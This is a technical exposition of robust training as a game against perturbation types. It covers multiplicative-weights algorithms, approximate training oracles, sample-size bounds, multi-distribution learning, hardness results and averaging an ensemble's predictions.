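The algorithm of Feige and colleagues keeps a separate weight for each pair of training example and corruption. All weights start at 1. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

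1. For each example, it divides the weights of the m corruptions by their sum, so that they become probabilities.
2. It passes all the corrupted copies, with these probabilities as weights, to a training oracle, which returns the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. It multiplies the weight of every pair that the new model gets wrong by 1 + η and leaves the other weights alone.

With η = 0.5, the cat's weight under blur rises to 1.5 and its weight under noise stays at 1, so its new probabilities are 0.6 for blur and 0.4 for noise. The lorry's are 0.4 for blur and 0.6 for noise, so the next model trains more on the blurred cat and the noisy lorry. Since an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, this rule is the earlier exponential update with step size ln(1 + η).

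The first step rescales each photograph's weights separately because the opponent can choose how to corrupt a photograph but not which photographs arrive. If a model misclassifies the cat photograph under every corruption, all of that photograph's weights grow by the same factor and the rescaling cancels the change. In boosting, by contrast, a hard example gains weight at the expense of easier ones.

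The training oracle performs ordinary error minimisation, which learning theorists call empirical risk minimisation, and does not need to treat corrupted examples differently. A developer who can train on weighted examples can therefore run the whole method. But each round uses m copies of every example, one for each corruption, so 60,000 photographs and 15 corruptions require 900,000 weighted images.

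### Why the training-set size entered the number of rounds

Write |S| for the number of training examples. Feige and his co-authors prove that the averaged ensemble and the opponent's average probabilities are both within ε of optimal on the training data if

T ≥ 4|S| ln m / ε²

An algorithm that keeps weights only on the corruption types needs only about ln m / ε² rounds, where m is the number of types. For 60,000 photographs, 15 corruptions and ε = 0.1, the stated condition requires about 65 million rounds. Without the factor |S|, the number of photographs, it would require 1,084.

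The factor is unnecessary because the algorithm runs multiplicative weights separately on each example, so the earlier regret argument applies to each run. Let M be the number of rounds in which the model got a given example wrong under that example's most harmful corruption. With an update factor of 1 + η, the opponent's regret on the example is at most ln m / η + ηM. Since M ≤ T, setting η = √(ln m / T) gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln m), or 2√(ln m / T) per round. This bound holds for every example, so it also holds for their average, regardless of the number of examples. The per-round bound falls to ε once T reaches 4 ln m / ε².

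The published proof adds the errors over all examples instead of averaging them. Let L* be the sum of M over the examples. The proof derives a gap of 2√(L*|S| ln m) / T and then replaces L* by T, which leaves |S| under the square root. But each of the |S| examples can contribute up to T errors, so the safe limit is L* ≤ |S|T. Using that limit and dividing by |S| to get the average error cancels |S|.

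Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, does this calculation and obtains the error term 2√(ln m / T). He runs the algorithm for 32 ln m / ε² rounds, although the later steps of his proof need 64 ln m / ε². The original conclusion that the algorithm runs in polynomial time holds with or without the factor of |S|. But for a developer who trains a network in every round, removing the factor makes an otherwise impossible run feasible, though it still requires a lot of computation.

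An opponent that sees the input therefore needs at most a constant factor more rounds than one that weights types, but it needs more memory because it stores m|S| weights instead of m. Montasser considers the more serious obstacle to be that time and memory grow linearly with m, because many perturbation sets of practical interest, such as all pixel changes below a certain size, are infinite. For a related algorithm of his own, he suggests replacing the explicit list of perturbations with a procedure that draws them at random, with probability proportional to an exponential score. This would sample according to multiplicative weights without storing them.

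### Shared clean data and the log m term

For an opponent that chooses among fixed types before it sees the input, a short calculation shows how much data the guarantee needs. Suppose the learner can choose from a finite class H of models, and the developer applies all m types to the same n clean photographs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one model's average loss on one type differs by more than ε between these photographs and new ones is at most 2e^(−2nε²). There are m|H| pairs of model and type, so the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most m|H| times as large. It stays below δ if

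n ≥ [ ln(2|H|/δ) + ln m ] / (2ε²)

With a million models, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, a single type needs 3,501 photographs and 15 types need 4,043. The 14 additional types require only 542 more photographs because every clean photograph provides an example of every type. The 15 versions of a photograph are far from independent, but adding up probabilities of failure does not require independence.

Mixing models requires no more data. The ensemble's loss on a perturbation type is the average of its members' losses on that type, so if every member's estimate is within ε of the truth, the ensemble's is too. The calculation also covers attacks that depend on the model, provided the class of models is finite, because any one model's loss under attack is still between 0 and 1 for each photograph.

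Most classes of interest are infinite, and for these the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces ln|H|. For classifiers with two labels, it is the largest number d of inputs that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. For example, classifiers that label every number above some threshold positive can give a single number either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative, so their VC dimension is 1. For straight lines that divide a plane into two sides, it is 3.

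With one source of data, on the order of (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² examples are enough for a class of VC dimension d. Blurring every photograph in a clean sample produces a sample of blurred photographs, and the same bound applies to it. Allowing each of the m types a failure probability of δ/m gives (d + log m + log(1/δ)) / ε², so the number of types again adds only a log m term. This argument doesn't extend to attacks that depend on the model, because the altered sample then changes with every model in an infinite class.

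### When the opponent sees the input

Against an opponent that moves second, estimating the loss of each model is no longer enough, because the loss of a mixture need not be the average of its members' losses. Suppose one model misreads a photograph only under blur and another only under noise. Each has a worst-case loss of 1 on that photograph, but an even mixture of the two has a loss of 1/2, whether the opponent picks blur or noise. The learner therefore needs enough data to estimate the loss of every mixture it might use.

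Feige and his co-authors replace each mixture with a plain average of models drawn from it at random. For a fixed failure probability, about 1/ε² models are enough to approximate the mixture to within ε. If each average contains N models, there are at most |H|^N averages. The logarithm of that number is N ln|H|, so the required sample is about N times as large as for single models. With N about 1/ε², this gives their sample size of order log(|H|/δ) / ε⁴. Halving ε takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for fixed types.

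Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, reduce the power of ε to two and extend the result to infinite classes. Their sample size is of order

[ m · VC(H) · log^(3/2+α)(m · VC(H)) + log(1/δ) ] / ε²

for any α > 0, where VC(H) is the VC dimension of the class. A conference version from 2019 had a slightly smaller first term, m log m · VC(H). Either way, the number of corruptions now multiplies the VC dimension, whereas for fixed types only its logarithm appears, as an added term.

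The factor m comes from analysing the largest of m losses as a single function. Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, study the class of functions formed by picking one function from each of m classes and taking the largest value at every point. They measure the richness of this class by its fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. They also report a mistake in the 2019 paper's proof that this dimension is at most 2 log(3m) times the sum of the dimensions of the m classes. They believe this bound holds for maxima, but the bound they prove for general classes has a squared logarithm.

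For affine functions (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) in d dimensions, they show that the dimension of the maximum does grow in proportion to dm log m. That lower bound allows a different function in each of the m places, but robust training applies the same model to all m corruptions, so its errors are easier to count. With n photographs there are nm corrupted images, which a class of VC dimension d can label in at most (enm/d)^d ways, where e ≈ 2.718 and nm is at least d. All 2^n patterns of success and failure on the photographs can occur only if this number is at least 2^n, so the VC dimension of the worst-case error is at most of order d log m.

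Montasser uses a bound of this kind to analyse the 2015 algorithm for infinite classes. He takes a majority vote of the models from all T rounds. If the vote is wrong on some corrupted input, at least half of the models are wrong on it, so the vote's error is at most twice the mixture's. He therefore guarantees an error of at most 2·OPT + ε, where OPT is the lowest worst-per-example error of any single model in the class.

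The vote of T models has a VC dimension of order d · T log T, and T is itself of order ln m / ε². With the additional factor of ln m for the choice of corruption, Montasser's sample size is of order

VC(H) (ln m)² ln(ln m / ε²) / ε⁴ + ln(1/δ) / ε²

Montasser's bound again depends on the fourth power of ε, but it depends on m only through logarithms. With a VC dimension of 100, ε = 0.1 and the unknown constants left out, the 2022 bound gives about 3 million examples for 15 corruptions, and Montasser's gives about 41 million. For a million corruptions, the figures are about 790 billion and 1.4 billion. The 2022 bound is therefore better suited to a short list of named corruptions, and Montasser's to a long list, if a developer can accept the factor of two in the error.

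Montasser leaves open whether the sample size must depend on m in general. For the case where some model in the class makes no errors under any corruption, he gives another algorithm whose sample size does not depend on m. That algorithm still calls its oracle a number of times that grows with log m, and he proves that no algorithm of this kind can avoid such growth.

These sample sizes are all unrealistic for a large neural network, because its VC dimension typically grows with its number of parameters. They are more useful for comparing settings, and they are smaller when a developer can generate every corruption from the same clean photographs.

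### When each type needs its own data

Software can blur a photograph, but a developer who doubts that simulated fog resembles real fog has to collect photographs taken in fog. Each perturbation type then has its own source of data, and a photograph collected for one type can't automatically be used for the others. In the finite calculation above, 15 types would need 4,043 photographs each, or 60,645 in total.

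Learning theorists call this setting multi-distribution learning. The learner can draw labelled examples from m unknown distributions and must produce a predictor whose error on the worst of them is within ε of the best that any single model in the class can achieve. Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab, Ariel Procaccia and Mingda Qiao introduced the problem in 2017, for the case where one model is right on all the distributions. In the general case, if the learner fixes all its sample sizes in advance, the best known methods need about dm / ε² examples, according to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025).

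Playing the game reduces this number, because the learner can also use the weights to choose where to collect data. To train on the current weights, the learner picks a source with probability equal to its weight and draws an example from it. Sources on which the models already do well lose weight, so the learner draws few further examples from them. Checking a finished model on one source takes only about 1/ε² examples, with no factor of d, since there is just one model to check.

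In 2022, Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao used this approach to learn finite classes from about (log|H| + m) / ε² examples, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The number of sources, m, is now added instead of multiplied. For infinite classes, they proved that at least about (d + m) / ε² examples are necessary, but their algorithm needed an additional dm / ε examples.

Closing this gap took two more years. A direct simulation of the game draws fresh data in every round. It trains on d/ε² examples in each of log m / ε² rounds, so the total includes a d/ε⁴ term. Pranjal Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao reached that rate in 2023 and posed reaching the optimal rate as an open problem. In 2024, Zihan Zhang and colleagues gave an algorithm that comes close to the lower bound, as did Binghui Peng in separate work.

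| Method | Examples needed, up to logarithmic factors | Rounds of data collection |
|---|---|---|
| All sample sizes fixed in advance | dm / ε² | 1 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, finite classes | (log\|H\| + m) / ε² | About as many as examples |
| Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao | d/ε⁴ + m/ε² | log m / ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + m) / ε² | log m / ε² |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | (d + m) / ε² | About √m |

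With d = 1,000, 15 sources and ε = 0.1, fixed sample sizes require 1.5 million examples and the optimal adaptive methods about 100,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The last column of the table matters because collecting data in many small rounds is slow. A team that photographs foggy roads can't go out for a handful of pictures each time the weights change. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by using the data already collected to limit how far the weights may move. The more examples a source has supplied, the better the learner can judge models on it, and the more weight it may receive. The algorithm plays the game within these limits and collects new data only when it needs to exceed them. About √m rounds of collection are enough, whatever the value of ε.

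When one model is right on every source, an even smaller number of rounds is enough to save a lot of data. Haghtalab and co-authors illustrate this with sources of unequal difficulty, though they use general formulas instead of the numbers here. Suppose that one source out of 100 takes d examples to learn, ten others take d/10 each, and the remaining 89 take d/100 each, but nobody knows which is which. A learner with three rounds can draw d/100 examples from every source, set aside the 89 it has learned, draw d/10 from each of the other 11, and finally draw d from the last one, for a total of 3.1d. With two rounds it has to skip a step, for example by drawing d/10 examples from every source and then d from the hardest, for a total of 11d. With a single round it needs 100d.

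Clean labels might be expected to lower the cost further. With one source, data requirements fall from order d/ε² to d/ε if the best classifier is wrong with at most some fixed probability below one half on every input, a condition known as bounded label noise. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that several sources do not enjoy the same saving, even if the learner may return a different classifier for each and one classifier is the best on all of them. For a fixed noise rate of 1/4, any method needs at least on the order of

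d/ε + m · min(1/ε², d/ε)

The second term is the number of examples needed for checking. Telling a classifier with an error of 25% from one with an error of 25% + ε takes about 1/ε² examples, and the learner has to be able to do this on every source, because the sources where its classifier falls short aren't known in advance. With d = 1,000, 15 sources and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 250,000 examples, of which 150,000 are for checking. The alternative, learning each source separately, takes d/ε examples per source.

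Simulated corruptions need much less data because one clean test set can be used to check a model under all 15 types. Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary number of photographs as ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²). For m = 15, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 32,000 photographs, compared with about 480,000 if each type needs its own set.

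## 2017: A guarantee when training is only approximate

The guarantee for the averaged ensemble assumes that the learner finds the best possible model for every set of weights. No known method trains neural networks that well. Training starts from random parameters, lowers the loss in small steps, and may stop at a network that is clearly worse than the best one. In 2017 Chen and colleagues showed that if every model's loss is within a factor α of the lowest possible for the current weights, the averaged ensemble's worst-type loss is within the same factor of the lowest possible, plus the regret term.

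### An oracle that is right up to a factor

An α-approximate oracle is a procedure that accepts any weights w on the perturbation types and returns a model x̂ with

L(x̂, w) ≤ α · min over x of L(x, w)

L(x, w) is again the weighted loss, and α is a fixed number of at least 1. A perfect oracle has α = 1. If α = 1.2 and the best model has a weighted loss of 0.25, the oracle may return any model with a weighted loss of up to 0.30. This oracle is called a "Bayesian oracle" in the original paper and a "stochastic oracle" in the conference version.

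The algorithm is the same game as before, with this oracle as the learner. In round t, the oracle receives the weights w_t and returns a model x_t, and the weighting player makes its usual multiplicative update. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs the averaged ensemble P̄. No step uses the value of α, so a developer can run the algorithm without knowing how good the training is.

### The proof

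Write τ for the lowest worst-type loss of any single model, and x* for a model that achieves it. In the running example with A, B and C, x* is C and τ = 0.4. Let R be the weighting player's regret per round. Then

worst-type loss of P̄
= max over i of (1/T) [ L_i(x_1) + ... + L_i(x_T) ]
≤ (1/T) [ L(x_1, w_1) + ... + L(x_T, w_T) ] + R
≤ (α/T) [ min over x of L(x, w_1) + ... + min over x of L(x, w_T) ] + R
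≤ (α/T) [ L(x*, w_1) + ... + L(x*, w_T) ] + R
≤ ατ + R

The first two steps use the definitions of the averaged ensemble and of regret, as before. Applying the oracle's guarantee in each round introduces the factor α. Replacing the best model for each weighting with x* cannot lower the sum, because the minimum is taken over a set of models that includes x*. The last line holds because a weighted average of x*'s losses is at most their maximum, τ.

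The standard bound on R, ln m/(ηT) + η/8, equals √(ln m / (2T)) at the step size η = √(8 ln m / T), so

worst-type loss of P̄ ≤ ατ + √(ln m / (2T))

Chen and colleagues state the theorem with a regret term of √(2 log m / T), which is twice as large. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gets the same constant from a looser bound, ln m/(ηT) + η/2, with η = √(2 ln m / T). Chen and colleagues use half that step size, √(log m / (2T)), which makes the standard bound one sixteenth larger than the term they state. The slip has no practical importance, because their step size is 0.71 times √(ln m / T), and any step size between about 0.76 and 10.6 times √(ln m / T) makes their term valid.

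With four perturbation types and 50 rounds, their term is about 0.24, which is a weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if training is perfect and a model loses only 0.1 on its worst type, the ensemble might lose 0.34. Reducing the term to 0.05 with six types takes about 1,430 rounds, or two months on one machine if each network takes an hour to train. With the standard constant, the term is 0.12 in the first case, and the second case takes about 360 rounds.

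### Competing with the best mixture

The proof compares the ensemble with the best single model. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare it with the best mixture instead. Mixing gains the learner nothing under fixed weights, so an α-approximate oracle for models is also one for mixtures. Replacing x* in the proof by the best mixture gives

worst-type loss of P̄ ≤ αv + R

where v is the game value. In the running example v = 0.3, so with α = 1.1 the bound falls from 0.44 + R to 0.33 + R. With α = 1 it is the earlier result for a perfect learner.

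The same example shows that no analysis could replace α by a smaller factor. Suppose α = 4/3 and the oracle returns C whenever the definition allows it. Under equal weights, C has an average loss of 0.333 and the best model 0.267. The ratio is 1.25, which is below 4/3, so the oracle returns C. Because C loses equally on blur and noise, their weights stay equal while the weight of rotation shrinks. The ratio rises towards 4/3 but never passes it, so the oracle returns C in every round. The ensemble consists only of copies of C, and its worst-type loss is 0.4, which is 4/3 times the game value.

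C is also the best single model, so with such an oracle the game does no better than one well-chosen network. The bound guarantees an ensemble that beats every individual model only if αv + R is below τ, which in this example requires α below 4/3 and enough rounds.

### A bound that shrinks faster

The appendix also proves a bound in which the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T:

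worst-type loss of P̄ ≤ α(1 + η)τ + ln m / (ηT)

The main text of an early version of the paper has an extra factor of 2 in the last term, but the proof does not need it.

A short way to derive the bound is to replace Hoeffding's inequality in the regret proof. Let X be the loss of x_t on a type drawn with probabilities w_t. For step sizes up to 1, the inequality e^z ≤ 1 + z + z² applies to z = ηX, and so

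ln E[exp(ηX)] ≤ ln(1 + η E[X] + η² E[X²]) ≤ η(1 + η) E[X]

The last step uses X² ≤ X, which holds for any X between 0 and 1, and ln(1 + z) ≤ z. Following the sum of the weights over T rounds, as in the earlier proof, then gives

max over i of (1/T) [ L_i(x_1) + ... + L_i(x_T) ] ≤ ((1 + η)/T) [ L(x_1, w_1) + ... + L(x_T, w_T) ] + ln m / (ηT)

and the remaining lines go through unchanged.

The drawback is that η now inflates the main term, though this matters little when the losses are small. Suppose there are six types, ατ = 0.02, and the developer wants a worst-type loss of at most 0.04. With η = 0.5, the inflation adds 0.01, and 359 rounds bring the last term down to 0.01. The standard bound needs 2,240 rounds for the same result. When ατ is above 1/8, however, the standard bound needs fewer rounds. Fifty rounds are too few for either bound to give a strong guarantee. With four types and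 η = 0.1, for example, the last term is still 0.28.

### What the proof takes for granted

Both bounds require losses between 0 and 1. The error rate meets this condition, but cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, does not, because it has no upper limit. In Chen and colleagues' test on corrupted digits, their robust methods had losses between 1.25 and 1.48 on the worst type of corruption.

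The guarantee still holds if the losses lie between 0 and a known limit B, but the regret bound per round becomes ln m/(ηT) + ηB²/8, which grows with B. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this standard extension. With the best step size, the bound is B√(ln m / (2T)). Keeping every predicted probability at or above 0.001 gives B = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, so with four types and 50 rounds the regret term is 0.81, compared with 0.12 when B = 1. If B is unknown, a developer can use AdaHedge, a version of multiplicative weights by de Rooij and colleagues that sets its step size from the losses seen so far. Multiplying every loss by the same positive number doesn't change AdaHedge's weights.

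Alternatively, the weighting player could use error rates while the network trains on cross-entropy. The regret bound then holds as stated, but the oracle has to be nearly optimal in error rate, which training does not directly minimize.

The assumption about the oracle is much harder to defend. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for training a neural network, and assume that it achieves some α for every weighting. One reviewer objected to the title, *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, for this reason. A non-convex loss can have many separate valleys where training gets stuck, and the reviewer argued that the difficulty lies in building the oracle, which the theorem takes as given. This description is fair, because the result reduces robust training to ordinary training and is only as good as that training.

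Nor can a developer measure α. Doing so would require the lowest possible weighted loss, which nobody knows for a large network. A second training run can show that α is too optimistic: if the oracle returned a model with a loss of 0.30 and another run under the same weights reaches 0.25, then α is at least 1.2. But no number of failed attempts to improve on a model proves that it is close to the best. The certificate from the average weights suffers as well. With a perfect learner, a run of the game shows how low any mixture could go. With an approximate one, the same calculation gives

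v ≥ (worst-type loss of P̄ − R) / α

which is useless without a value for α.

The theorem assumes an oracle that works under every weighting, but the proof uses only the T weightings that the game reaches. If the factor in round t is α_t, the bound holds with the average of α_1, ..., α_T in place of α, so one bad training run among fifty weakens the bound only slightly. The first inequality in the proof needs no oracle: however bad the training, the ensemble's worst-type loss on the training data is at most the average weighted loss that the developer observed during the game, plus R. The developer still does not know how much lower a better learner could have brought this loss.

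A multiplicative factor is also an odd measure of quality when the best loss is close to zero. If some model makes no errors under any perturbation type, an α-approximate oracle must always return a model with zero weighted loss, however large α is. According to a footnote in the conference version of Chen and colleagues' paper, the results extend to an oracle with a fixed additive error, the form that later work on attacks uses.

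In one of their applications, α has a proven value. Suppose a campaigner can give a message to k people in a social network, who pass it on, but knows only that the true network is one of m candidates. A greedy rule picks the people one at a time, each time adding whoever most increases the weighted average reach across the candidates. For every weighting, this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible average. Chen and colleagues tested it on a network of 7,115 people and 103,689 links, drawn from votes on Wikipedia. They made ten candidates by keeping each link with probability 1%. After 200 rounds, the mixture of ten-person groups reached 94.3 people in the worst candidate network, compared with 83.4 for the strongest baseline. The reviewer considered this the paper's only theoretically solid application.

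### Infinite families

Rotations by any angle up to 30 degrees form an infinite family, and multiplicative weights cannot store a weight for every angle. Chen and colleagues' appendix covers some infinite families by replacing the list of types with a parameter u from a convex set U, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The weighting player now chooses a point in U and moves it uphill:

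1. Add the gradient of the loss L(x_t, u) with respect to u, taken at the current point u_t, to a running total.
2. Multiply the total by the step size η and take the nearest point of U as u_{t+1}.
3. Pass u_{t+1} to the oracle, which returns a model within a factor α of the best for that parameter.

If every point of U is within distance D of the origin, the step size η = D/√(2T) gives a worst-case loss of at most ατ + D√(2/T).

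Moving u by some distance must change the loss by at most that distance. The loss must also be concave in u, which means that halfway between two parameters it is at least the average of the losses at the two ends. A finite family fits this description, with the weights as the parameter, because the weighted loss is linear in them. But the gradient is then the vector of the m losses, whose Euclidean length can reach √m, so after rescaling, the required number of rounds grows with m instead of ln m. For 15 types this means about 5.5 times as many rounds, so multiplicative weights remains the better choice for a finite list.

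Most perturbations of interest don't meet the theorem's concavity requirement. For example, a network trained mainly on upright letters has a lower loss at 0 degrees than at 30 degrees in either direction, but a concave loss can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends. Gradient steps on the angle could then settle at one extreme even if the loss is higher at the other.

A grid is often more practical. Rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of one degree make 61 types. If the average loss changes by at most 0.02 per degree, the average loss at any angle is at most 0.01 higher than at the nearest grid point. Reducing the regret term to 0.05 then takes 823 rounds, only about 2.3 times as many as for six types, although every round requires measuring 61 losses. A grid doesn't work for pixel attacks, because a grid over hundreds of pixels has far too many points to list.

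### Training against a single draw

The oracle in Chen and colleagues' method receives the whole list of weights. The guarantee no longer holds if the next model is instead trained on a single perturbation type, drawn at random with probabilities equal to the weights. This would be simpler, and each type would still receive the right share of the training over many rounds.

The problem came to light in robust optimisation, a neighbouring field that looks for decisions that remain acceptable under every possible error in the data. In *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*, Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014) proposed finding such a decision by repeatedly calling an ordinary solver that takes the data as given. In one of their methods, the opponent changes the data by gradient steps like those above. For problems that are not concave in the errors, they also gave a method based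 on the follow-the-perturbed-leader update. This method adds random noise to the accumulated record of past decisions, picks the single scenario that looks worst under the noisy record, and passes that scenario to the solver.

Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, constructed a small problem on which the random method fails. The opponent picks a scenario from the triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1). The decision maker picks a point from the triangle with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0), and tries to maximize the product of the two choices' first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates.

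| Decision | Scenario (1, 1) | Scenario (−1, −1) | Scenario (2, 1) | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | −3 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The best decision is (0, 0), with a worst payoff of 0. No decision can guarantee more, because its payoffs under (1, 1) and (−1, −1) always sum to 0. A solver given one corner scenario at a time never returns (0, 0). It returns (0, 1) for (1, 1) and (2, 1), and (−2, −1) for (−1, −1), so the average of its answers lies on the line segment between (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The best point on that segment is (−0.4, 0.6), which puts weight 4/5 on (0, 1) and 1/5 on (−2, −1). Its worst payoff is −1/5, and running more rounds cannot raise the average's worst payoff above that.

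The solver also achieves a payoff of at least 1 in every round. The theorem of Ben-Tal and colleagues would then imply that the average decision has a payoff close to 1 in every scenario, which is impossible here.

The error is in how the proof uses randomness. A regret bound for a player who draws its move at random compares expected payoffs and assumes that the opponent's reply does not depend on the draw. Here the solver replies to the draw. Pokutta and Xu call an opponent anticipatory if its move may depend on the player's random choice in the current round, and non-anticipatory if it may depend only on earlier rounds. They call a learner strong if it has low regret even against anticipatory opponents, and weak if it has low regret only against non-anticipatory ones. Any deterministic rule with low regret is strong, since it makes no random choice to anticipate. Rules that need randomness,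 such as follow the perturbed leader, are generally weak.

Multiplicative weights is a strong learner when the player's move is the whole weighting, because past losses fully determine that move. If the player instead draws one perturbation type from the weighting, it is a weak learner.

Pokutta and Xu find that the counterexample does not affect Chen and colleagues' oracle, because that oracle chooses its decision based on the weighting. Suppose the weights are 0.55 on (−1, −1) and 0.45 on (2, 1). The weighted payoff is −0.1 for the decision (0, 1) and −0.6 for (−2, −1), so the oracle picks (0, 0), which it would not pick for any single scenario. Pokutta and Xu prove the general result for any strong learner facing an approximate oracle. They obtain the same bound, in which the factor multiplies the best worst-case value and the strong learner's regret is added.

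For networks, the failure looks like the one caused by putting all the weight on the worst type. If the learner trains each model on a single drawn type, it produces only specialists and never a model such as D, which is decent on every type but best on none. Drawing a new type for each batch does not cause this failure, because the weights stay fixed while the network trains.

Drawing a single scenario per round can also work if the learner does not see it before moving. Pokutta and Xu let both players move simultaneously, each knowing only the earlier rounds, and show that two weak learners are then enough. The error is the sum of the two players' regrets per round. But the learner has to keep its regret low over the whole sequence, and a training routine that finds a good network for one weighting does not automatically do that.

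### Why the answer is a mixture

The theorem gives a distribution over up to T models, and its guarantee no longer holds if we draw one model and keep using it. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an extreme example with k data sources and k classifiers, where each classifier is always wrong on a different source and always right on the others. An even mixture of the classifiers has an error rate of 1/k on every source, but any single classifier has an error rate of 100% on one of them.

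Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single model with a worst-type loss close to τ is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect oracle and a modest number of loss functions. An efficient method for finding one would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

Chen and colleagues start their proof from set packing, which is known to be NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a collection of sets drawn from m elements contains k sets, no two of which share an element, where k is less than m/4. They turn this into a robust problem with one loss function for each element. A solution, which corresponds to a model, is a choice of exactly k items from a list, and its loss is the sum of the items' losses.

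| Item on the menu | Loss under function i |
|---|---|
| Specialist item for function j (k copies for each j) | 0, or 1/k if i = j |
| Set item for set r | 1/(km), or 2/m if set r contains element i |

For any fixed weights, the perfect oracle is easy to build. It chooses all k specialist items of the function with the lowest weight. That weight is at most 1/m, so each item adds at most 1/(km) to the weighted loss, and no set item adds less than that. The oracle therefore always returns specialists, and its answers contain no information about the sets.

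A good single solution, by contrast, would reveal whether the packing exists. If k of the sets are disjoint, choose their set items. Each element lies in at most one of them, so every loss is at most 2/m + (k − 1)/(km), which is less than 3/m. If no k sets are disjoint, every solution contains either two set items that share an element, which gives a loss of at least 4/m, or a specialist item, which gives at least 1/k and hence more than 4/m. A method that always came within 1/m of the lowest worst loss, or within a factor of 4/3, could tell the two cases apart. (The theorem as printed has an error of k/m, but the proof supports only 1/m.)

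With 12 elements and k = 2, the lowest worst-case loss of a single solution is at most 0.21 if the packing exists and at least 0.33 if it does not. A mixture that picks one of the 12 functions at random and chooses its specialist items has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.08, under every function, whether or not the packing exists.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and a particular family of corruptions may be much easier. In Chen and colleagues' influence experiments, the best individual group in the mixture had 99.5% of the mixture's worst-case reach on the Wikipedia network with ten candidates, but only 51% on an artificial network of 100 people.

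Larsen and colleagues proved a hardness result that is closer to classification. They use pairs of data sources that contain the same inputs with opposite labels, so a coin toss errs on exactly half of each source. A deterministic classifier can match this error rate only if it labels half the inputs in every source positive, and finding such a labelling for many overlapping sources is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard even if training on any one weighting is easy and the learner knows all the sources exactly.

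Perturbations can create such conflicts. In the earlier example of the light and dark cards, guessing at random on the ambiguous reading keeps the error at 25%, but any fixed answer is wrong on 50% of the cards under one of the two rules.

When each input has the same label, or the same label probabilities, in every source, Larsen and colleagues can efficiently convert a mixture into a deterministic classifier. For each possible input, they draw one model from the mixture and use its answer every time that input appears. The effects of the random draws average out over many different inputs. The algorithm treats very common inputs separately, because a single bad draw would matter there. Blurred and noisy photographs probably come close to meeting the condition on labels, since blurring one photograph rarely produces the same image as adding noise to a photograph with a different label. The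 deterministic classifier still needs all the models in the mixture. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as the cross-entropy is, averaging the models' predictions is a simpler way to obtain one classifier.

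## 2017: Turning many models into one classifier, and the test on corrupted digits

After T rounds of the game, a developer has T models but needs one answer for each input. The theorem covers a classifier that picks one of the models at random for each input. It runs only one network at a time, but the developer must store all T, and the same input can get different labels on different runs. Averaging the models' predictions gives a repeatable answer but requires running all T networks. Averaging their parameters would leave only one network to store and run, but there is no proof that this works for neural networks.

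### Averaging the predictions

A network's prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each label. Write p_t(z) for the prediction of model x_t on an input z, and let

p̄(z) = (1/T) [ p_1(z) + ... + p_T(z) ]

Chen and colleagues prove that p̄ keeps the guarantee if the loss ℓ(p, y) is convex in the prediction p. Convexity means that the loss of an average of two predictions is at most the average of their two losses. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of predictions, so on every input z with correct label y

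ℓ(p̄(z), y) ≤ (1/T) [ ℓ(p_1(z), y) + ... + ℓ(p_T(z), y) ]

Apply perturbation type i to all the inputs and average both sides over the data. The result is

L_i(p̄) ≤ (1/T) [ L_i(x_1) + ... + L_i(x_T) ]

The right-hand side is the expected loss on type i of a model drawn at random. Since the inequality holds for every type, it also holds for the type on which p̄ does worst, and so

worst-type loss of p̄ ≤ worst-type loss of a random draw ≤ αv + R

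where the last step is the theorem for approximate oracles, with v the game value and R the regret per round.

Cross-entropy is convex in the prediction, so averaging the models' predictions gives a loss no higher than the expected loss of picking one model at random. If one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, and picking one at random has an expected loss of 1.204. The averaged prediction gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. Averaging helps more when the models disagree more, and it changes nothing when they all agree.

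Chen and colleagues stress that the loss doesn't have to be convex in the network's parameters. They describe the averaged classifier as a neural network with one extra layer, which combines the outputs of the T networks. It therefore lies outside the set of networks the oracle can return, which is how it can do better than any of them.

The regret term R requires bounded losses, which rules out cross-entropy but not a squared loss. One suitable choice is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. This loss is convex in the prediction and lies between 0 and 1, so both the regret bound and Jensen's inequality apply.

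### Attacks on the averaged classifier

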